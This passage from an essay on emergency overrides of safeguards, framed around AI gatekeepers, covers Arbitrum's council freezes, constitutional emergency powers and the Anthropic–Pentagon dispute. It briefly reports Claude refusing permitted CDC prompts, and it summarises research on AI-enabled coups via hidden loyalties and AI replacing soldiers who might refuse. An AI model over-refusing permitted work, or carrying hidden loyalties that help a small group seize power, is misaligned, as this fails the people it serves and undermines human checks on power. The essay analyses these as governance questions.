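At stage 1, six of eight members must agree, and the rollup can fail in two ways. The proof system may fail while at least three members are broken, which leaves too few to correct it. The chance of three or more broken members is 3.81 percent, so this contributes 0.0381p. Alternatively, six or more members may be broken and force a wrong result themselves, which has a probability of 0.0023 percent. The total is

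0.0381p + 0.0023%

In the model, stage 2 has a single proof system. No other system can contradict it, so the council never acts and the risk is p.

Stage 1 is safer than stage 2 when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 < p, that is, when p is above 0.0000234 / 0.9619, or about 0.0024 percent. Stage 1 is safer than stage 0 when 0.0381p + 0.0000234 < 0.002728, that is, when p is below about 7.1 percent. A council with a high quorum is therefore the safest choice for any proof system that fails between about one time in 14 and one time in 41,000.

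This looks like a strong case for an override, but it depends on members failing independently. Buterin acknowledges that they could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. Something like this common-mode failure had already happened before the Arbitrum freeze. On 1 April 2026, attackers drained about $285 million in twelve minutes from Drift, a trading platform with its own security council. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the attackers had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries, and deposited over $1 million of their own money to win trust. They eventually obtained what the briefing likens to a pre-signed "blank cheque" from the council.

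Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the whole council fails together, and that otherwise Buterin's assumptions hold. The risk at stage 1 becomes

1% + 99% × (0.0381p + 0.0023%)

Removing the override is now safer when p is below about 1.04 percent, more than 400 times the previous threshold. The upper threshold stays at 7.1 percent because a shared failure harms a stage 0 council just as much.

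| Chance that the proof system fails (risk at stage 2) | Risk at stage 0 | Risk at stage 1 | Stage 1 with a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 1.38% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 1.01% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 1.00% |

Adding members barely changes this if the members can fail together. With Arbitrum's quorum of nine out of twelve and a 1 percent chance of shared failure, the lower threshold drops from 1.04 to 1.03 percent. With no shared failure, it drops from 0.0024 percent to less than 0.00002 percent. As a rule of thumb, an override makes the system safer only while the proof system is more likely to fail than the council as a whole.

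Nobody knows either probability for a real AI gatekeeper. The model also treats every failure as equally bad, although on the power grid a wrong release could do much more harm than a false block.

Buterin concludes that stage 0 is almost never justified, but warns against rushing to stage 2, especially if doing so takes effort away from making the proof system more reliable.

### One member to delay, many to overrule

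Buterin notes that people usually object to a high quorum because six signatures may take too long to collect when a critical bug appears. He proposes letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks to give the others time to act, while still requiring six signatures to overrule the proof system.

In his model, the chance that all eight members are broken is one in 100 million, so someone could almost always raise the alarm. But the chance that at least one is broken is 57 percent, so the council should expect some needless delays. It could limit the damage by following L2BEAT's rules for emergency pauses by smaller groups, which require each pause to expire automatically and the group to wait before pausing again.

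This sets a low quorum for stopping and a high one for releasing. That works for money, because most people can wait two weeks for a withdrawal, but people in homes without heating cannot wait long for several engineers to sign.

Arbitrum One has not adopted this arrangement. According to L2BEAT, no group smaller than the council's full quorum can take emergency action there, even to pause the network.

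### Moving a thief's money without the key

On 18 April 2026, attackers stole tokens worth about $290 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues a token backed by ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The tokens could move between blockchains over a bridge that relied on one verifier to confirm each transfer. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) describes how the attackers took over two of the servers that supplied the verifier's data and flooded the others with traffic. The verifier then confirmed a transfer that had never happened. The attackers deposited most of the stolen tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed ether against them.

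About 30,766 ETH of the proceeds ended up at an address on Arbitrum. Normally, only someone with an address's private key can sign a transfer out of it. DL News' *Arbitrum takes back $71m from Kelp DAO hacker* quotes council member Griff Green on the "countless hours of debates" before the members decided to act. According to jemhs's *The Bounded Authority Problem*, they decided roughly sixty hours after the theft.

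The council did not need the thief's key. Messages from Ethereum enter Arbitrum through a contract called the inbox, and the council can replace the inbox's code. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) sets out what it did in one indivisible operation:

1. It installed a new version of the inbox with an extra function that could send a message as if from any address.
2. It used this function to send a transfer from the thief's address to a new address that nobody holds a key to.
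3. It restored the original inbox.

The foundation reported that this happened at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but it evidently wrote the wrong date. BlockSec traced the transfer to 03:35:08 UTC on 21 April, which was 11:35 p.m. on 20 April in New York. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. New York time on 21 April, almost a day before the time the foundation gave.

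The council's speed probably mattered. The thieves also held about 50,000 ETH on Ethereum itself, out of the council's reach. They began moving it less than five hours after the freeze, and by the next day they had spread it over 103 addresses. The freeze may have prompted them to hurry, but they were unlikely to leave the money on Arbitrum untouched for weeks while token holders voted.

Under Arbitrum's rules, the thief controlled the ether and was free to move it, so the council briefly changed those rules to freeze it. This went further than an ordinary override, which only lifts a block, because the proof system had worked correctly and had blocked nothing. The equivalent on the power grid would be a power to undo a switching action that had passed every check.

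The freeze also complicates Buterin's view that distrust of the proof system is the only valid reason not to go straight to stage 2. A stage 2 council could not have acted, because there was no bug in the proof system to justify it. People who approve of the freeze think the council should do more than repair software.

The council took another emergency action a month later, this one closer to its usual purpose. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* of 24 May 2026 reports a flaw in the contracts that carry out the network's governance decisions. The foundation alerted the council early on 22 May, and the council completed the repair about 66 hours later. No money was at risk, so the council had less need to hurry. Still, neither action suggests that a quorum of nine could act fast enough to help an engineer who has ten minutes.

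### A public record without written criteria

Anyone can inspect the transactions that the council signed. This is a far better record than the log at Bad Aibling, which the dispatcher filled in from memory, but it doesn't show why the members thought their actions were justified. BlockSec reports that law enforcement gave the council information about the thief's identity. If that information had been wrong, all nine signers could have made the same mistake. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen assets to an innocent person's address.

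Most replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze, but several asked for written rules on what justifies an emergency action, who may request one and what the council must disclose afterward. One praised the council for acting within a "narrow scope", but BlockSec points out that the same method could move any asset at any address on Arbitrum One, and that only governance norms, not the code, prevent this. Constitutional theorists have long raised similar questions about emergency powers.

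After the freeze, the council left the decision on what to do with the money to the Arbitrum DAO, whose members hold the network's ARB tokens and vote on its affairs. In the later discussion, one council member said his work on the council in this matter was complete and that he was now speaking only as a voter. A small group had taken the urgent, reversible step and left the final one to a much larger group. A power company cannot always divide a decision this way, because it cannot hold a switching action for seven weeks as the council could hold money at a frozen address.

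### The vote and the restraining notice

On 25 April, Aave Labs (the company behind the lending service) and four other organisations asked the DAO to release the ether to repay people harmed by the theft. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) estimated that the full procedure would take about 49 days. Some voters thought this was too slow for users with loans at risk. Others wanted to know how the money would be divided if it did not cover all the losses.

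The proposal also included an indemnity, in which Aave Labs promised to pay every council member's legal costs and losses from the freeze, without limit, except in cases of wilful misconduct or fraud. This protects override holders who act in good faith. But the promise came from a party that wanted the money released, and a council might become more willing to act for those who can afford such promises. An AI gatekeeper's operator would do better to insure its override holders in advance, regardless of who benefits from the release.

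In a preliminary vote, 90.96 percent of the voting power supported the release and the rest abstained, as The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reported. By then, lawyers for people with old court judgments against North Korea had also made a claim on the money, serving a restraining notice on the DAO on 1 May. Charlie Gerstein, one of the lawyers, posted the notice's text in the forum. The judgments it lists total about $877 million before interest, roughly twelve times the value of the frozen ether.

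The creditors, relying on reports that North Korea's Lazarus Group had carried out the theft, argued that the ether was North Korean property and could go toward the unpaid judgments. Aave LLC, an American company belonging to Aave Labs, asked the court to lift the notice, arguing that the attribution was speculation and that a thief does not own what he has stolen in any case.

On 8 May, Margaret Garnett, a federal judge in Manhattan, allowed the DAO to vote on moving the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. According to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, the restraint would still apply after the move, so Aave LLC could not spend or transfer the ether without the court's permission. The judge did not decide whether the creditors or the victims of the theft should have it.

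Aave Labs amended the proposal to match. The original plan would have sent the ether to a shared wallet that needed signatures from three of four organisations, while the new plan named only Aave LLC. L2BEAT's governance team, which votes in the DAO, supported the change and denied that it set a precedent for courts compelling the DAO to act, because it considered the vote the DAO's own choice. It was a choice in the sense that the judge did not order a transfer, but the notice had left voters only two lawful options, the court's route or leaving the money frozen.

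During the public vote, a voter compared the proposal's text with its code and found that the code would transfer 0.05 ETH (about $100) less than the text stated. Another participant explained that the difference would cover the transaction fee. An AI gatekeeper's operator could similarly publish the exact command that a release would carry out, at least when there is time for others to read it.

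### Does using an override attract more demands?

Critics of the freeze predicted that authorities would start compelling the council to act, a concern DL News reported within days. The broader claim is that people who see an override work for someone else will want it used for them too.

The creditors' actions are good evidence for part of this. Before the freeze, only the thief could move the ether, and a restraining notice to an unknown hacker would have achieved nothing. The freeze put the money under the DAO's control, and less than two weeks later the notice arrived, addressed to the DAO as the holder of North Korean property. However, the creditors wanted money that the council had already frozen and did not ask it to freeze anything else.

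The council used the same power again about six months later. On 30 October 2026, it froze about 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB after $6.3 billion was stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes the same temporary change to the inbox. The assets were worth about $30 million, according to Brooks's *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026), and the freeze revived the debate about the council's power.

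On 5 November, Binance asked the DAO to hand over the assets. The request closely followed Aave's, with a 49-day timetable and an unlimited indemnity for council members, as the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Binance also promised to suspend the transfer if a court prohibited it. By early December, the vote had reached the quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

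Courts were involved this time too. On 1 December, Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reported that a judge in Abu Dhabi's financial district had given holders of the stolen funds six weeks to return them. The article listed the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

Two freezes are too few to establish that the first caused the second. The Binance theft was enormous, some of the proceeds were on Arbitrum, and the council might have acted even without a precedent. Both freezes followed large, well-publicised thefts, so there is no sign yet of the council using the power in doubtful cases. But the first freeze did make the second easier, because it had shown that the method worked and provided a model for returning the money.

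A court may not need a demonstration. The law firm Travers Smith describes a 2023 English case in which the High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending application, to recover stolen assets through a known weakness in its own software. Apparently nobody had designed that weakness as an emergency power, but the court could order the company to use it because the company was able to. The firm expects that courts may now make similar orders against people who help govern networks like Arbitrum.

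The claim is therefore partly right. An override attracts demands by existing, and more people learn whom to ask when it is used in public. A power company that released a blocked action for one hospital should expect calls from other hospitals, factories and perhaps a minister. Written conditions would help the engineer on duty refuse, because the engineer could point to one the caller had not met. A narrow override would also help, because a court or a minister can demand much less from someone who can release one refused command than from a council that can rewrite the rules.

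## Emergency powers in constitutions: who decides that rules are suspended

Arbitrum's council had no written criteria for an emergency when it froze a thief's money. Constitutions often leave a similar gap. They let someone suspend some of the limits on government in a war, a revolt or a disaster, but rarely define these events closely. The German jurist Carl Schmitt concluded that whoever decides when to suspend the limits is the true ruler. His conclusion is the most extreme form of the worry about override holders.

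### Schmitt's argument

Schmitt's book *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." An exception is an emergency so severe that the ordinary law no longer fits. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt* describes the definition as a first step in his critique of liberal faith in the rule of law. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers write rules for circumstances they regard as normal.
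2. They cannot foresee every emergency, so no rule can list all the cases in which it should stop applying.
3. Someone therefore has to judge, at the time, whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.
4. Whoever makes that judgment can set any rule aside, and so has the highest authority.

According to a passage quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Carl Schmitt and the Question of Competence* (2008), Schmitt thought the most a constitution could do for an unforeseen emergency was "to indicate who can act in such a case". It could name who holds the override but not specify when they may use it.

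The first three steps are hard to dispute. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear regulators banned operators from overriding safety systems and had to add an exception 16 days later. The people who write an AI gatekeeper's specification will have the same difficulty foreseeing when an override is needed.

The fourth step does not follow. Someone must judge each emergency, but it doesn't have to be the same person every time, and other people can review the judgment. A constitution can let one person declare an emergency, another use the emergency powers and a third end it. It can also keep some limits in force during the emergency, much as a train driver who overrides a stopping point still cannot exceed a set speed.

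Schmitt could answer that a worse emergency might require setting those limits aside too. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* argues that even the most extreme emergency powers never make a state entirely subject to one person's will, because formal laws are not the only constraints on power; soldiers, for example, can ignore an order.

### Germany under Article 48

Germany's 1919 constitution made the president the override holder. Under Article 48, if public order was seriously disturbed or endangered, he could take the measures needed to restore it. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. He had to inform parliament, the Reichstag, immediately and withdraw any measure it rejected. The article called for a further law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

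Friedrich Ebert, president until 1925, used Article 48 on 136 occasions by the usual count. On some he used it to put down armed uprisings from the left and the right, and on many to pass economic measures during the hyperinflation of 1923. The republic survived these crises, which is an argument for having given him the power.

From 1930, governments without a majority used the article to replace ordinary legislation. Historians commonly give these figures:

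| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

In July 1930 the Reichstag used its veto to reject a decree on public finances, but President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the parliament the same day and issued a new version of the decree before the next election. Another article of the constitution allowed him to dissolve the Reichstag, so the override holder could dismiss his own reviewers. After the election, the Social Democrats tolerated the decrees because they feared a different government would be worse.

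On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended the seven rights. Adolf Hitler, by then chancellor, used it to arrest thousands of opponents, and it stayed in force until 1945.

These events support Schmitt only in part. The power to declare an exception helped destroy the constitution, but Hindenburg held that power and Hitler became Germany's ruler, with the help of a party, a private army and control of the police. Schmitt was not a neutral observer. In 1932 he defended the national government in court after it used Article 48 to take over Prussia, the largest German state, and in 1933 he joined the Nazi Party.

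A power company manager would be in a position like Hindenburg's if they could both release blocked actions and reassign the people who review the releases. The company can avoid this by having the reviewers report to someone else.

### Rome: one person declares, another acts

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino describe a different model, that of the Roman Republic. When the Senate saw an emergency, it advised the consuls, the two heads of government, to appoint a dictator. One of them then chose someone else for the office. The dictator had sweeping powers for at most six months, and his task was to restore the existing order.

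Under the Roman dictatorship, the people who declared an emergency gave up power to someone who could not declare one himself. This reduces the temptation to invent an emergency, which Article 48 did nothing to address. *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, a New Rambler review of a book by the historian Benjamin Straumann, describes the dictatorship as subject to law. Scholars still disagree about the details, and van den Berge's *Roman Dictatorship* disputes the common view of the dictator's powers.

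The separation worked only while powerful Romans respected it. Sulla obtained a dictatorship without a time limit after winning a civil war in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both commanded armies that nobody in Rome could resist. The separation can also fail if the two officials collude or one appoints an ally.

On the grid, a shift manager could declare an emergency while the engineer chose which actions to release. The manager would have no favored action to get approved, and the engineer could not release anything unless an emergency had been declared. But splitting these roles would not help if both people relied on the same frozen meter.

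### Ackerman's rising majorities

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman was more concerned with how emergencies end. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he feared that each new attack would bring another round of repressive laws. He proposed emergency powers that would expire unless Congress renewed them by increasingly large majorities. He set out a timetable in *The American Prospect* but said he was not committed to the exact numbers.

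| Period | Votes needed in both houses | Senators who could end it, if all 100 vote |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None; the president acts alone | – |
| Next two months | Simple majority | About half |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 31 |
| Each later two months | 80 percent | 21 |

The main strength of this scheme is that the emergency ends if Congress does nothing, so the president has to keep persuading people outside his own party. South Africa's constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it, which takes a simple majority the first time and 60 percent after that.

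But large majorities are easy to find when people are frightened. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1 and the House by 357 to 66. Both votes would have cleared even Ackerman's 80 percent threshold. Later, though, the same threshold could let 21 senators end emergency powers while the danger was still real, or demand favours for letting them continue.

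Other scholars objected to what the temporary powers would allow. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, criticised Ackerman for accepting the detention of people without individual evidence against them. A time limit does not make that fair to an innocent detainee. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, attacked the idea of setting the constitution aside in times of danger.

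Rising majorities, where each extension needs more approvals, suit a suspension of the gatekeeper better than a single release, because a release that takes effect in a second has nothing to extend. A power company could let one engineer suspend the gatekeeper for an hour, then require two signatures for the next four hours and three after that.

### Breaking the rule openly

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, proposed handling emergencies outside the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argued that officials facing a catastrophe may sometimes have to break the law, and that they should then admit it publicly. The public decides afterward whether to approve, which it can do through a pardon, a law that protects the officials from lawsuits, or a jury's refusal to convict. If the public disapproves, the officials may lose their jobs or go to prison.

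Abraham Lincoln did something close to this at the start of the American Civil War in 1861. He enlarged the army and navy without the approval of Congress, asked for it in July, and received it in August. He did not fit the model perfectly, because he argued that some of his other measures had been legal.

Gross's approach leaves the rule as strict as before, so an exception made in one emergency does not become normal practice in the next. The personal risk should make officials reluctant to act without a very good reason. But that risk may also deter an honest official who is right, and the approach depends on candour from people with strong reasons to hide what they did. Public approval is also a poor test of whether an action was justified. In 1942 the US government began removing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes, most of them American citizens. Congress and the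 Supreme Court accepted this, and the country apologised only in 1988.

Gross's approach relies on officials being able to disobey the law, but an engineer cannot move the breakers if a gatekeeper blocks the command. The approach therefore requires a physical way around the gatekeeper, such as a manual switch behind a seal. The company's rules would forbid breaking the seal, and an engineer who broke it would have to report it and accept the outcome of a review.

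### Surveillance first, a court order within seven days

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allows immediate action but sets a deadline for review. The government normally needs an order from a special court before it may wiretap a suspected foreign agent in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the wiretap before the court does, but must have grounds for believing that the suspect meets the usual legal test and must tell a judge of the court at the time.

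The government must then apply for an order as soon as practicable, within seven days at most. If it does not apply, or if the court refuses, the surveillance must stop. The government generally cannot use what it learned about Americans, except when someone's life or physical safety is in danger.

This is stronger than most hospital review arrangements, where the log might go unread. Here the override lapses unless an outside body approves it, and the agency loses much of what it gains from a wrong one. The emergency changes only when the court decides, not the standard of evidence it applies.

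The deadline has grown, however, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. By comparison, police who start an emergency wiretap in an ordinary criminal case have 48 hours to apply.

The court also hears only the government's account in most cases. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former campaign adviser to Donald Trump. The court had approved all four, and these were ordinary applications, with more time for checking than an emergency allows. A reviewer who depends on the override holder for the facts can easily repeat the holder's mistake. A panel that reviews releases on the grid should therefore get its readings directly from the instruments.

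### Emergencies that Congress does not end

Congress tried to put a time limit on presidential emergencies as well. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave the president about 470 special legal powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on old declarations and set conditions for new ones. The president must specify which powers he is using, and an emergency expires after a year unless he renews it. Every six months, each house of Congress is supposed to consider a vote on ending it.

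The US president can renew a national emergency alone, as often as he likes. About 50 were in force by 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran, and every president since has renewed it.

The act originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a majority vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *INS v. Chadha*, that Congress cannot take legally binding action in this way. Congress changed the act in 1985, and a vote to end an emergency now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

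In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two thirds. If everyone votes, ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, while under Ackerman's scheme 21 senators would eventually be enough.

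Party loyalty is another obstacle. The National Emergencies Act lets members of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency after a set number of calendar days. In March 2025, the Republican majority in the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward that number for certain emergencies behind Trump's tariffs.

A less troubling explanation is that most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals, and many members of Congress want the sanctions to continue. The emergency has become the ordinary legal basis for a policy, much as the exception for opening patient files became routine in Norwegian hospitals. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, with the president's signature, a month before he planned to end it himself.

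An expiry date is weak protection if the person who holds the override can extend the suspension alone. A power company that suspends its gatekeeper should require someone else to approve each extension.

### AI and the people who might refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it, and he cannot dissolve the assembly. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had entered the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited the outcome to citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

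*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove that last protection. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do their work instead. According to the paper, a small group could benefit if leaders deploy AI that is openly loyal to them, if someone builds in a hidden loyalty, or if a few people have sole access to the most powerful systems.

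Some researchers want AI developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with a coup, test systems for hidden loyalties, and divide control among several parties. Such a rule gives little protection if a president or a company's chief executive can lift it alone. Emergency overrides are especially dangerous because leaders who want to stay in power illegally often begin by declaring an emergency.

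The argument assumes that AI can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, which no government has yet tried. An AI that refuses to help with a coup also has to distinguish one from a lawful response to a real revolt, and it may refuse to help a legitimate government in a crisis. Still, the argument supports treating some limits differently from others. For example, a company could let one engineer release a switching action on a local grid, but let no one person lift an AI's limits on using force against people.

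### A supplier's limits on the American military

In 2026 a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about who may decide such exceptions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The usage policy for the Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

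Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The Department held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) quotes a statement by the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, that no company would "dictate the terms" of the military's operational decisions.

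Officials supported this position with an emergency scenario. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December 2025 Under Secretary Emil Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during such an attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of Anthropic's proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

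The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which the weapon was a nuclear missile, the meeting took place in January, and an official summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work it out. Anthropic denied this too. Michael later stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call in real time for permission to cross a red line. The public evidence does not settle who is right.

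The two accounts describe different overrides. If Anthropic offered a written exception for missile defence, the military could have relied on it without asking anyone. If the military would have had to telephone Anthropic, the objection is strong, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. But a written exception covers only the emergencies that someone foresaw, so the Department would still have faced Schmitt's second step.

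### What the limits could actually stop

The two disputed limits on Claude were contract terms. Claude's limits had no world model or proof certificate, so they were not a formally verified gatekeeper. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the Department used the model. Anthropic could not change a model or shut it down after delivering it. The special government version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

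In a missile attack, the Department could therefore have used Claude without calling anyone and defended the breach of contract afterward, much as Gross proposed. The contract might still have mattered, since the military has to plan and train for missile defence long before an attack.

Claude's training can also lead it to refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These refusals were probably mistaken, and resolving them required Anthropic to work with the agency and its technology partners. A military customer has reason to worry about similar refusals in combat, although its own tests before deployment should find many of them.

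### Who decided that the matter was urgent

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Fortune reported that Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

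Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract. Neither side disputes that the Department may cancel it. The court cases are about the much harsher supply chain designation, which excludes a company from military work. Hegseth's original order also barred military contractors from doing any business with a designated company.

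One of the laws that Hegseth used has an emergency override. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the Department must normally notify a company and give it 30 days to respond before a designation. If the secretary determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he can act first, but he may depart from the procedure only as far as the urgency requires. Hegseth used this exception. Anthropic argued that there was no emergency, because the Department had accepted the same limits for more than a year, planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and continued negotiating after the designation.

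Federal judges have disagreed about the result. In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had shown no urgency that justified denying it a hearing. Michael replied that Anthropic was still designated a risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

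In September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the law with the emergency exception (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). His reasoning concerns future models, which Anthropic would still train, so it is compatible with the finding that the company cannot alter a model already in use. But the ruling treats a supplier's ability to build in limits as a security risk in itself, which could discourage companies from offering the military any safeguard it cannot remove.

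On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

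Unlike Schmitt's sovereign, Hegseth has to answer to judges, but their review has been slow. In April the same court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It was reluctant to manage how the Department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation, which Hegseth made without notice on the ground that it could not wait 30 days, has therefore been in force for nine months while the courts consider whether he was entitled to make it.

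## What the cases share and where they differ

People have overridden safeguards on railways, aircraft, reactors, hospital systems, financial networks and governments under very different rules.

| Override | Who declares the emergency | Who acts | Protection that remains | Duration | Record | Reviewer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute signal, Bad Aibling, 2016 | The dispatcher | The same dispatcher | None against an oncoming train | One train at one signal | Counter and written log | Supervisor; accident investigators | Twelve deaths |
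| Air data unit switched off, Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | The crew | The crew, on technicians' advice | Alternate law, without stall protection | Rest of the flight | Flight and voice recorders | Accident investigators | Safe landing |
| Emergency cooling stopped, Three Mile Island, 1979 | The operators | The same operators | The reactor had already shut down | Until operators restarted the pumps | Plant data | The NRC | About half the core melted |
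| Written exception for American reactors, since 1983 | The plant | The plant, once a senior operator or manager approves | All other licence limits | While immediately needed | Call within an hour; report within 60 days | The NRC | No total in the NRC's guide |
| Break-glass access to patient files | A member of staff | The same person | Login and access log | Temporary | User, file and stated reason | The hospital | In Norway, a related exception became routine |
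| Drug cabinet override, Vanderbilt, 2017 | The nurse | The same nurse | Warnings only | One withdrawal | Drug, user and time | The hospital; federal inspectors | One death |
| Freeze of stolen ether, Arbitrum, April 2026 | The Security Council | At least nine of its twelve members | None in the code | One operation, then a freeze until a vote | Public transactions | Token holders; a court | $71 million frozen, then contested |
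| Article 48, Germany, 1919–1933 | The president | The president and his government | Rights outside the seven listed | No fixed limit | Published decrees | Parliament, which the president could dissolve | Loss of basic rights until 1945 |

In every row, whoever decided that there was an emergency also acted on it. The two jobs can be separated. Roman consuls named someone else as dictator, and under federal rules in the eCFR, the national security exception for American reactors applies only after the government has established that a national security emergency exists.

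The evidence people had varied much more. The dispatcher, the reactor operators and the nurse all relied on the panel, gauge or screen that had already misled them. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level was one of several problems. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the instruments also indicated that the stuck relief valve was closed, and that the reactor vessel had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The Lufthansa crew got help from people who were looking at other data, but that took time. The BFU (2015) reports that an automatic message carried the readings of all three vanes to the technicians at 08:11, 41 minutes before they suggested that two vanes might be frozen.

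We can't estimate from these cases how often overrides go wrong, because investigators write long reports about collisions and meltdowns, while a successful override may leave only a line in a log. Data on false blocks are just as patchy. After the Lufthansa flight, the BFU collected airlines' analyses of how often vanes had stuck, but these used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know. When it published its interim report, it had not yet worked out how likely a repeat was.

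### When an override does more good than harm

An override is worthwhile if the false blocks it lifts would have done more harm than the wrong releases it causes. Nobody has measured these harms for an AI gatekeeper, but we can use hypothetical numbers to show how much the answer can change.

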